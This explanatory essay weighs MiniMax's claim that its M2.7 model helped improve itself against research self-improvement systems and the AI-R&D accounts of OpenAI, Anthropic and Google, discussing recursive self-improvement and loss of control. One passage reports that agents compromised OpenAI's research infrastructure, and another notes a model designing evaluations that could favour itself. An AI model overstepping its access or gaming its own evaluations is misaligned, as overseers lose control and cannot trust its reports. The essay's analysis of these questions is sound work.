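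In a correction meant to shrink the claim, CIW again changed what the figure measured by calling it a share of "the operational work". MiniMax's workflow begins with a researcher's idea and includes the decisions along the way, so operational tasks are only part of it. If those tasks made up 60 percent of the workflow, and M2.7's contribution was entirely operational, then handling 30 to 50 percent of the workflow would mean handling between half and five-sixths of the operational tasks.

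MiniMax's English announcement called M2.7 "our first model" to take a deep part in improving itself. By mid-April, a machine-translated item on the Hong Kong financial site AASTOCKS had called it "the industry's first model" to do so. On launch day, lmlearning.cn's version had already omitted the "our". OpenAI's earlier account of GPT-5.3-Codex makes the broader claim hard to defend.

Mentat's *The model that tuned itself*, an undated piece published after the release of the weights, compared the internal evaluations to a model "grading its own homework". Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* drew on the company's May report. Neither the 30 to 50 percent figure nor the 30 percent gain came with enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it, so Raschka treated both as examples of how MiniMax uses the model in its own development. Raschka still thought them noteworthy because M2.7 was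 improving infrastructure that later model runs would use.

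## Was the hundred-round loop recursive self-improvement?

M2.7's loop only partly met the first of the two tests, and MiniMax has published nothing that bears on the second. The edits to the scaffold persisted, but the company has not shown that they helped with tasks outside its own evaluation sets, or that the edited system was better at finding the next edit. Researchers have run several similar loops with better evaluations. The gains sometimes carried over to new tasks and sometimes didn't, and it was much harder to show that a system had become better at improving itself than to show that it had become better at coding.

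### The two tests applied to M2.7

An edit to a scaffold persists almost automatically. A change M2.7 kept was a new version of some files, and it would apply to every later task until somebody removed it.

The first test also requires that the change still help with unfamiliar work, and the only evidence on this point is MiniMax's list of improvements. Some of them, such as loop detection, should help on almost any codebase, but the best temperature and repetition penalties may well suit only one model and one kind of task.

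For the second test, it matters whether the edits changed the system that made them. The loop involved solving programming tasks inside the scaffold and rewriting the scaffold's code in response to failures. If M2.7 did both in the same scaffold, each edit it kept also changed the editor. If it did the rewriting from a separate harness, the loop left the editor unchanged, apart from any notes it had made. MiniMax introduces the loop as an example of the model's ability to "recursively evolve its own harness", which favours the first reading, but describes what M2.7 edited only as "an internal scaffold".

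On the first reading, the loop meets the weaker definition of recursive self-improvement that Zhou, Yu and colleagues use, because the system modified itself, kept the changes and went on working in its revised form. Among the stronger definitions, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires a positive "recursive gain", which means the new version must either need less effort than the old one to make the next improvement of similar size or get a bigger improvement from the same resources. M2.7 might meet this standard if the edited version could improve a fresh scaffold as much in 60 rounds as the original did in 100.

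The edits MiniMax listed all concern how an agent solves programming tasks. None was meant to improve the loop, and none changes how it diagnoses failures or decides what to keep. They could still have helped the loop indirectly, because rewriting a scaffold is itself a programming task.

Even a published score for every round would not show whether the loop was recursive self-improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate the problem with two systems that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to the first system's score and 0.8 to the second's, because the second is easier to improve. If the old improver works on the first system and the new improver on the second, the new one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally capable. In an ordinary loop, the improver and the system it works on change together, so a rising curve doesn't show whether the improver got better or the system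 became easier to improve. A flattening curve doesn't show that the improver stopped getting better, since M2.7 might have been getting better at finding faults while the scaffold had fewer left to find.

The swap test avoids this problem. MiniMax could have had M2.7 improve two copies of the original scaffold for perhaps 20 rounds each, running in the old harness for one copy and the improved harness for the other, but it has reported no such comparison.

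### How much of the 30 percent was real?

MiniMax's 30 percent could be a relative gain, a gain in percentage points, or even a 30 percent drop in failures, which would raise a score from 40 to 58. Knowing which one MiniMax meant would not show how much of the gain was real, because the loop used its scores to choose its edits.

Suppose the evaluation set has 200 tasks and the coding agent's true success rate is 50 percent. Its score in any one run will typically differ from the true rate by about 3.5 percentage points, which is the standard error, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200). A score of 47 or 53 percent would therefore be ordinary.

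If M2.7 tried 100 variants of the scaffold and none made any difference, their measured scores would scatter around 50, and the loop would keep the highest. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value, so the winner would score about 59 here. The loop would therefore report a gain of almost 9 points, or nearly 18 percent, from changes that do nothing. On 200 fresh tasks, the winning variant would score about 50.

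Chen, Zhu and Zheng also calculate that if such a loop keeps any version that beats the best score so far, it will accept about four of 99 proposals even when none truly helps. Its log would look a lot like progress, with long flat stretches, occasional steps up and no steps down.

The false gain depends heavily on the number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the best of 100 useless variants would score about 54. With 70 tasks, it would score about 65, a relative gain of 30 percent. MiniMax does not say how many tasks it used.

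This example exaggerates the problem because it treats every task as a coin toss and every variant's luck as independent. If an agent always solves the same easy tasks and always fails the same hard ones, its score hardly varies between runs, so luck can add little to the selected variant's score. Running every variant four times and averaging the scores would also halve the random error, and MiniMax may have done something like that.

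The example shows why a loop needs a held-out test, but it doesn't show that MiniMax's gain was noise. The changes MiniMax lists are plausible improvements, though some are more likely than others to have been selected because of noise. A systematic search through sampling parameters tries many similar settings and keeps the highest-scoring one, much like the example. Loop detection, by contrast, fixes a fault that is visible in the logs.

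More runs would not fix the related problem of overfitting, where an edit really helps on the tasks in the set but not elsewhere. If 12 of the 200 tasks involved dates, a rule about checking date formats might raise the score by several points and be almost useless on another codebase. A held-out test catches both problems. MiniMax only needed to run the first and last versions of the scaffold on an equally large set of new tasks, which would have taken about a fiftieth of the testing it had already done.

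Many other studies also leave this out. Of the 90 studies in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's review, 60 percent reported results on tasks that were not used to choose changes, and 22 percent ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the outcomes. An AI assistant did much of the first reading. In a random sample that a person also read, the figures were lower, at 45 and 14 percent.

### How comparable systems work

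M2.7's loop has a well-known predecessor in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed in 2025 with researchers at the University of British Columbia. The system starts with a single coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The agent rewrites its own code while the model inside it stays frozen, and the system then scores the new version on a coding benchmark (*Darwin Godel Machine*, 2025). M2.7 kept or reverted each change, but the Darwin Gödel Machine stores its agents in an archive and can return to any of them. When choosing which agent to modify next, it favors those with high scores and few offspring, so a mediocre version may still lead to a good one later.

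The agent in the archive that codes best may not produce the best descendants, however. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, therefore rates an agent by its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it pools the results of all those descendants. It then picks the next agent to expand at random, with odds that favour branches with good records but still give little-tested ones a chance.

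Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, is simpler. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as repeatedly editing one artifact and keeping each edit that improves a validation metric. M2.7's loop followed nearly the same rule. But the artifact that autoresearch edits is not the agent, so even a very successful run leaves the agent unchanged. Autoresearch also chooses edits by the validation metric, so the final score on that metric is biased upward, as in the noise example.

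Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI have their own system, AIDE², which improves a research agent through two nested loops. In the inner loop, the research agent works on tasks such as training a model to reach a target score, revising its solution until it has used up a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The research agent sees only public scores while it works. The outer loop grades its final solutions on private data and accepts a rewrite only if the average private grade beats the best so far. Since the budget is fixed, a rewrite can't win by using a larger one. The models also stay the same. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the changes, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash runs the agents under test.

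ELITE avoids selection on noise more radically, by never using task scores while improving the agent. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes seven proposals for fixing weaknesses in its own code and implements each one separately. It then reads the seven resulting programs, works out which changes are compatible, and combines them in one new version. Automatic checks reject versions that don't run properly. In one round, one proposal let the agent read a command's complete output and another told it whether the command had failed, and the new version did both. These are basic repairs, much like M2.7's loop detection.

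None of these systems change the model's weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a 27-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen3.5 edit itself, using a method they call self-rewriting. The model reads its graded answers to practice problems, writes code that changes some of its weights, and compares the edited and original versions on the same problems. The software blocks ordinary training, so the model has to choose every change by reasoning about it.

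In one session, the model found that most of its answers hit the length limit, although nearly all the answers it finished were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, found a direction in which they differed, and slightly weakened that direction in two places. Its first attempts, in late layers of the network, made the results worse, but an edit to layer 8 worked.

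### Did the gains carry over to new tasks?

Sakana AI reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its SWE-bench score by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's score on Polyglot, another coding benchmark, rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, most of which the system had not seen. About two thirds of the gain remained on the full benchmark, which is a good result, but reporting only the scores on the 50 tasks would have overstated the improvement.

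Ren and colleagues gave both Gödel machines a harder test, running them and ELITE from the same, much stronger starting agent with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two Gödel machines chose edits by their scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Ren and colleagues then tested the finished agents on those tasks and on two other benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs of each system.

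| Agent | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose by 44 percent in relative terms on the tasks that guided it and fell slightly elsewhere. An announcement that gave only the first column would have sounded more impressive than MiniMax's. Luck probably didn't produce most of the 27 points, because ELITE gained nearly as many on the same tasks without access to any scores. More likely, the Gödel machines fixed the weaknesses those 60 tasks exposed and little else.

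The comparison is limited because ELITE's developers ran it and its test sets were small. When they repeated it with a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 6 and 8 points on the two other benchmarks, although this was a single run. But a variant of ELITE shows a similar pattern. When Ren and colleagues had ELITE pick the highest-scoring of its seven versions instead of combining them, it reached 91.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than the ordinary ELITE on the other two benchmarks.

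AIDE² provides stronger evidence that a harness can improve in general ways. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The seven acceptances are weak evidence by themselves, because a loop with no real improvements would accept about four, and two further runs accepted two and four. The agent being rewritten never saw the private grade, but the outer loop used it to choose the winner, so 0.778 is again the best of many noisy scores.

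Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run. The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, and matched or beat a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. One benchmark involved improving the core of a physics-based weather model, which was unlike any task used for selection. These results are fairly good evidence that the gain was lasting and general, and comparable evidence is missing for M2.7.

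The best version also depended on the test. The agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, including the weather model. One of the final agent's new rules, meant to avoid picking a lucky high score, never changed which solution it picked. A loop can keep useless edits along with useful ones, and the total gain does not show which edits produced it. Some of the edits M2.7 kept could also be useless.

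Self-rewriting also improved accuracy on unseen problems. Before submitting an edit, the model received the result of one test on reserved problems and could then withdraw. It withdrew five times in the first eight such sessions. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. These were mathematics problems from the same collection as the practice problems, so they test whether the edit works on new examples, but not on new kinds of work. The edit mainly reduced the number of answers that ran out of space, so the model seems to have learned to finish more often and not necessarily to reason better.

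Other evidence is less encouraging. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which automatic improvement of harnesses did not consistently beat using the same amount of compute for more attempts at each task, and generalised poorly to held-out tasks. Sakana AI lists "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment" among the failures it has seen in two years of building such systems. The published figures don't show whether M2.7's edits resemble AIDE²'s or helped only on the tasks used to select them.

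### Did any system become a better improver?

This was not tested in ELITE, and autoresearch leaves the improver unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also rewrite itself better. This is reasonable for coding agents, including M2.7, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* warns that the best current agent may not produce the strongest descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses such differences to choose parents, but it doesn't show that later agents are better parents than earlier ones.

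Srikanth and colleagues tested this directly with what they call an ignition test. In AIDE²'s main run, the agent that Weco's engineers had built wrote all the rewrites, and the improved agents wrote none. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the engineers' agent worked on next. In the ignition test, the engineers' agent and the improved agent from step 47 each spent 50 steps improving copies of the step-47 agent.

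Over three runs each, the average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved editor and 0.782 for the human-engineered one, which took two years to build. The self-improved editor got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the other after about 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They also didn't test the original starting agent as an editor, so the results don't show how much the self-improved editor had improved on it, if at all.

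Fan and colleagues' model began all eight sessions from its original weights, so no edited model made the next edit, even though their claim that it "keeps getting better" over the sessions sounds like recursion. The model submitted three edits, each better than the one before. If the sessions were independent, three edits would come out in rising order one time in six, so the order is weak evidence that the model was learning to edit.

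Another result from the same experiments is more relevant to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Fan and colleagues gave the same task to smaller models from the same family. The smallest made no edit. The two middle ones broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights, and one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. Only the largest measured something before editing and acted on its tests. *Dalek* mentions a similar pattern in STOP, an early system that ran a code-improving program on its own code. Its average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. More capable models therefore seem to be better at improving themselves, as Good's argument requires. But the larger models became more capable through ordinary training, so these results don't show that a model can improve itself and thereby get better at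 self-improvement.

*Hyperagents* contains the best evidence so far of a system that got better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and several universities, started from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed, hand-written procedure determines what the agent improves next. They made that procedure editable too. Their program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

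The researchers first let the system improve on two jobs: predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then transferred the results to a third job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the meta agent. They let it produce up to 50 new task agents and measured how much the best of these improved on the first. Because the meta agent could no longer change, this test isolated its skill at improving task agents.

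The original meta agent produced a median improvement of zero. Agents from earlier runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the researchers had adapted by hand to the first two jobs, also produced almost no improvement. Agents from the new system produced a large improvement, and a further experiment showed that nearly all of it came from the transferred meta agent rather than the task agent transferred with it. The meta agents had added features such as a lasting memory and a record of which versions performed well, which were useful for improving agents at any job.

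This is very close to a swap test, with five runs of each method, and the system passed. But the initial task agent scored zero at grading mathematics because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement probably came from fixing that. The failure of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents shows only that their skill at improving did not transfer to a job outside coding. They may still have become better at improving coders.

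A list of edits that included a better way of diagnosing failures, or a memory of which kinds of change had worked, would have been some evidence that M2.7's loop was improving its own method. MiniMax says elsewhere that its harness revises its memory mechanisms, but does not connect this with the 100 rounds or measure its effect.

### Has self-improvement begun to accelerate?

A system that becomes better at making improvements is only one step toward the intelligence explosion that Good described. Wu and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

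The newer results do not overturn this. In their November revision of *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues wrote that their experiments do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. In one ELITE run that Ren and colleagues documented in detail, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0 to 81.7 percent, and the next four together added only 5 points. Another run, with the stronger model Claude Opus 5.5 and a different starting agent, began slowly. Its score rose from 71.7 to 73.3 percent with the first accepted version, 80.0 with the third and 83.3 with the sixth. AIDE²'s accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which also shows no sign of speeding up.

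Slowing gains do not prove that the improvers stopped getting better, because the remaining faults may have been harder to fix. Rising gains would not prove the opposite either, since fault difficulty could also affect them. To establish acceleration, researchers would need a series of swap tests in which each new improver beat the last by a growing margin. Srikanth and colleagues ran six 50-step loops for a single comparison, could not tell which of the two editors was better, and judged the additional runs too expensive.

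## How does MiniMax's account compare with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google?

OpenAI made a very similar claim six weeks before MiniMax, and by the end of November 2026 Anthropic and Google had also said their models were doing a good deal of the work on the next ones. MiniMax's launch account was more specific than OpenAI's about how the model and its researchers divided the work. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since published measurements of everyday work in their laboratories, along with definitions, trends and warnings about how to interpret them, and MiniMax has published nothing similar. Google has given the least detail, although its claim is one of the largest.

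### OpenAI's claim for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2026) called the company's new coding model "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Early versions helped OpenAI's staff train and deploy later ones, which is also how M2.7 could take part in its own development.

The research team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run. Codex tracked patterns throughout the run, analysed the quality of interactions and proposed fixes. It also built applications that showed researchers how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier ones.

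The engineering team used Codex to adapt the harness to the new model. When users ran into odd failures, Codex helped find bugs in how the software assembled the model's input. It also helped trace the cause of low cache hit rates. A cache stores the results of earlier computation, so a low hit rate means the servers repeat work. During the launch, the model resized clusters of GPUs, the chips that run it, as traffic changed.

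GPT-5.3-Codex also helped measure its own performance. During early testing, a researcher wanted to know how much more it got done in each turn of a conversation. The model wrote several simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how users responded, and how far each task had progressed. It ran these rules over all the session logs and wrote a report. OpenAI concluded that users were happier and that the agent made more progress per turn with fewer questions. A model that designs a test of its own performance could easily design one that favors it, but a person can read rules like these and check them against a few conversations.

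Much of this resembles the routine of MiniMax's reinforcement learning team, in which the agent watches runs, reads logs and corrects code. The two companies differ more on the harness. OpenAI's engineers used Codex to adapt theirs, whereas M2.7 edited a scaffold by itself for more than 100 rounds. Some of OpenAI's other examples, such as scaling GPU clusters and repairing a cache, make a finished model cheaper or faster to run but have little to do with building one, so they are weak evidence that the model created itself.

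It is also unclear which model did which tasks. OpenAI says in general terms that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex debugged their own training, but it credits most of the individual tasks to "Codex", the name of the whole product, so the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, may have done some of them. If so, it would have been helping to build its successor rather than working on itself.

OpenAI gave no figure for the model's share of the work, and "instrumental" could mean almost any share. It wrote of a "powerful acceleration" of its teams and reported that many researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months earlier. MiniMax's figure of 30 to 50 percent is vague, but it implies that the model still could not do at least half of the workflow.

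### What OpenAI measured by September

OpenAI gave many more numbers in its September report on its own laboratory, *Research acceleration* (2026). It announced that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern". This is its term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028.

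M2.7's role in March fits the first part of that definition, because a MiniMax researcher supplied an idea and the agent ran the experiment. MiniMax did not say how long a task M2.7 could handle, so it is unclear whether it would meet the second part.

OpenAI's simplest figures measure how heavily its staff use agents. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* (2026) counts output tokens instead, and reports that median use in the company's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. These figures rise when agents get more done, but also when people let agents run longer on the same task.

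OpenAI also measured how long its agents ran. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. A researcher who works an eight-hour day with three agents running throughout would produce a ratio of 3. That does not mean the agents do as much as three extra colleagues would, because the total includes time spent on dead ends.

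The ratio shows how much the choice of unit matters for MiniMax's figure. If "share of the work" meant share of the hours, OpenAI's agents would have done 3.1 of every 4.1 hours, or about 76 percent. That looks far higher than MiniMax's 30 to 50 percent, but the two numbers are barely comparable if MiniMax counted steps in a workflow. Another OpenAI percentage could mislead in the same way. Its average engineer generates 99 percent of their output tokens with Codex rather than ChatGPT, so the figure measures which product engineers use, not how much of their work AI does.

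OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

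This fits MiniMax's slogan that humans steer while models build, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because planning takes few words. An agent might write 50 tokens to recommend an experiment and 50,000 tokens of code to carry it out, so planning would be a tiny fraction of its output even if researchers always followed its recommendations. OpenAI's direct statement that people set the research priorities is better evidence.

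Some of OpenAI's most convincing evidence comes from records of researchers asking colleagues for technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which those requests moved. Nobody created these records to show that agents work, so they are harder to inflate than a token count. They cover only troubleshooting, but that is also a large part of what MiniMax described.

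OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. MiniMax gave no intervention rate for M2.7, so "handling" a step could mean finishing it alone or finishing it after a researcher had corrected the agent several times.

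OpenAI draws fairly cautious conclusions from these measures. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company notes that its computing power also grew, which could explain part of the increase. It counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It expects overall research progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

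### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic and Google have both published the share of their code that AI writes. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025.

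Anthropic says its figure is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly given a higher estimate of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers the lower figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because the remaining lines include automatically generated files, which no person typed.

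Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced on 22 April that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, with engineers approving it. The share was 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). It was around 30 percent in 2025, presumably earlier in the year, according to Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026).

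Google's percentage covers the whole company, including teams that work on search, maps and its phone operating system, so it gives little information about the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. The researchers who build Gemini may rely on AI for more or less of their code than the average Google engineer does.

Programmers who don't build AI models also use these tools heavily. EconoTimes cites a survey by the software company Sonar in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42 percent of their code in 2025. Sonar defines AI-written code more loosely than Anthropic does, but a high share of such code doesn't mean that a model is building its successor. MiniMax reports the highest share, saying that its research harness contains "zero human-written code", but that figure covers only one program.

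By October, Pichai no longer thought the share of AI-written code was worth measuring. Google now tracks productivity and quality instead, as Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*. That seems sensible, because once the share reaches 75 percent it can grow by only another third, however much the models improve.

Anthropic's other measure, lines of code merged per day, has no upper limit. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. The company does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have no direct reason to pad their code. The baseline also shifts slightly within the piece. The introduction compares engineers' present output with 2021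 to 2025, while the later passage compares it with 2024, although output had already begun to climb in 2025.

Together, Anthropic's two figures seem to imply that its engineers write more code without Claude than they did in 2024, which is unlikely. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024. An eightfold increase makes 800, and if Claude wrote 80 percent of them, 160 lines a day are not attributed to Claude, more than the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Yet one Anthropic employee reported writing no code for about five months. Many of the 160 lines are probably Claude's work that the tracking missed or files that software generated, as Anthropic suggests, and Claude's true share is probably well above 80 percent.

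Many of Anthropic's staff think the code Claude writes was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal, though not all agree. Claude also checks proposed code changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website.

### How much more the staff think they produce

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much AI helped them. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, an advanced Claude model, as they would have without AI.

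The question covered only the kinds of projects that respondents would have worked on anyway. This condition matters because people are more likely to take on less valuable work when labour is plentiful. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But if nobody would have spent four years on it, Anthropic gained the fixes without saving four years of work.

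Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. It thinks many respondents may not have considered the biases and subtleties in the question. It also cites research by METR, an independent evaluation group, showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still finds the overall claim plausible. MiniMax provided no similar poll or warning with its figure, which could also be a staff estimate.

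Anthropic's accounts of individual jobs are also easier to assess than MiniMax's. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crash, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. MiniMax describes the same kind of work only as a general routine and does not identify a particular fault or say how much time was saved.

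Activity in a laboratory is only an indirect sign of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company, later estimated how fast capabilities were advancing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

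A doubling in a laboratory's pace of progress is compatible with a fourfold gain in individual output, because progress doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to output. METR's estimate comes from an outsider and concerns the models themselves, which gives it an advantage over every company figure in this comparison. But readers can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

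### Who chooses the experiments?

MiniMax, OpenAI and Anthropic all leave the most important choices to people. In MiniMax's routine, a researcher brings the idea and returns for critical decisions. Anthropic says that in engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. It reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, and considers humans still better at research taste, which includes knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

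At OpenAI, people decide which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. MiniMax says its harness has safety guardrails, but it has given no example of people stopping the agent.

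Google may have gone further in letting AI agents choose experiments. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said on the laboratory's podcast on 19 November that agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next versions of Gemini and use it to run experiments (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, adds that the agents decide which experiments to run and manage their own budgets.

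This sounds like more freedom than M2.7 had in its work for the reinforcement learning team. But it could mean either that Google's agents choose which settings of a known method to try next, as M2.7 did in its 100-round loop, or that they decide when to drop one line of research and begin another. Google has not disclosed which experiments the agents control or what share of its computing power they have.

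The budget is still meaningful because computing power is scarce even at Google. Part of Kavukcuoglu's job is to help settle disputes between teams over the company's custom AI chips, according to موريس's *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (2026), an Arabic version of a *Financial Times* interview. If agents receive some of those chips to use as they judge best, human researchers presumably have fewer. A laboratory would be unlikely to give agents many chips unless it valued the results, although the agents' share may be very small.

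In the same interview, which appeared on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement with Gemini's recent gains and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since October. Ten days before the interview appeared, he had said on the podcast that the laboratory was still far from a complete loop, in which a system would develop successive generations without people.

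The two remarks are compatible, because recursive self-improvement in the feedback sense does not require full automation. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes Google's approach as using AI systems to help scientists design, train, debug and improve successor systems.

It is harder to tell how much of Gemini's progress this explains. Kavukcuoglu also told the *Financial Times* that nothing had changed overnight, and that investments the laboratory had decided on six or seven months earlier had gradually produced results. He said another strength was that Google makes its own chips, data centres, models and products. Google has not said how much each of these factors contributed. MiniMax's account has the same problem, since the company credits M2.7's gains to both self-evolution and better training data.

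The companies also differ in what they want to happen next. Kavukcuoglu said that Google would not give up human oversight entirely, for fear of losing control of a superintelligent system. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and wants the law to require companies to track their progress toward it publicly. MiniMax writes in its announcement that it expects development to move gradually toward full autonomy, "without human involvement".

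### The four accounts side by side

The table covers MiniMax's statements of March and May 2026, OpenAI's of February and September, Anthropic's of June and Google's from April to November.

| | MiniMax | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks handed over | Reviewing literature, launching and monitoring experiments, fixing code, editing a scaffold | Debugging training, adapting the harness, finding cache faults, scaling GPU clusters, analysing logs | Writing most production code, repairing training jobs, checking code changes | Writing most new code, running experiments for the next Gemini |
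| Figure given | 30 to 50% of a workflow; 30% gain from the loop | None in February; 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August | Over 80% of merged code; 8 times the code per engineer; about 4 times the output | 75% of new code; none for the agents' share of computing power |
| How the company measured it | Not stated for the workflow; internal evaluation sets for the loop | Agents' running time compared with human working time | Lines attributed to Claude; lines merged per day; a poll of 130 staff | Share of company-wide code that AI generated and engineers approved |
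| What people kept | Goals, ideas, critical decisions and review | Priorities, choice of ideas and results, decisions to scale, pause or deploy | Choice of problems, judgement of results | Approval of code and overall supervision; otherwise little detail |
| Harness | Edited without people for over 100 rounds | Adapted by engineers using Codex | Not described | Not described |
| Training | Settings and code of experiments | Monitoring, debugging and proposed fixes | Training infrastructure | Experiments for future models |
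| Weights | Possibly, through training runs | Possibly, through training runs | Possibly, through training code | Possibly, through experiments |

In the companies' accounts, AI affects a model's weights only through the training process. None describes a model editing its own weights directly, as the Qwen model did in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

MiniMax's account is the most specific about the harness. It lists the six steps of the loop, describes some of the changes M2.7 found, and reports a total gain. OpenAI says Codex helped optimise its harness but gives no number and no example of an optimisation, apart from the bugs it found. MiniMax also follows a single experiment from a researcher's idea to the agent's merge request and smoke test, which shows roughly where the agent's part begins and ends. OpenAI's February announcement is a collection of separate examples, and Google's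 statements describe no experiments.

Timing explains some of the contrast with the American companies. When MiniMax launched M2.7 in March, its account was at least as informative as the one OpenAI had just given for GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic published detailed measurements three months after MiniMax's announcement, and OpenAI did so six months after it. But MiniMax's technical report in May mostly repeated the same figures instead of adding similar detail.

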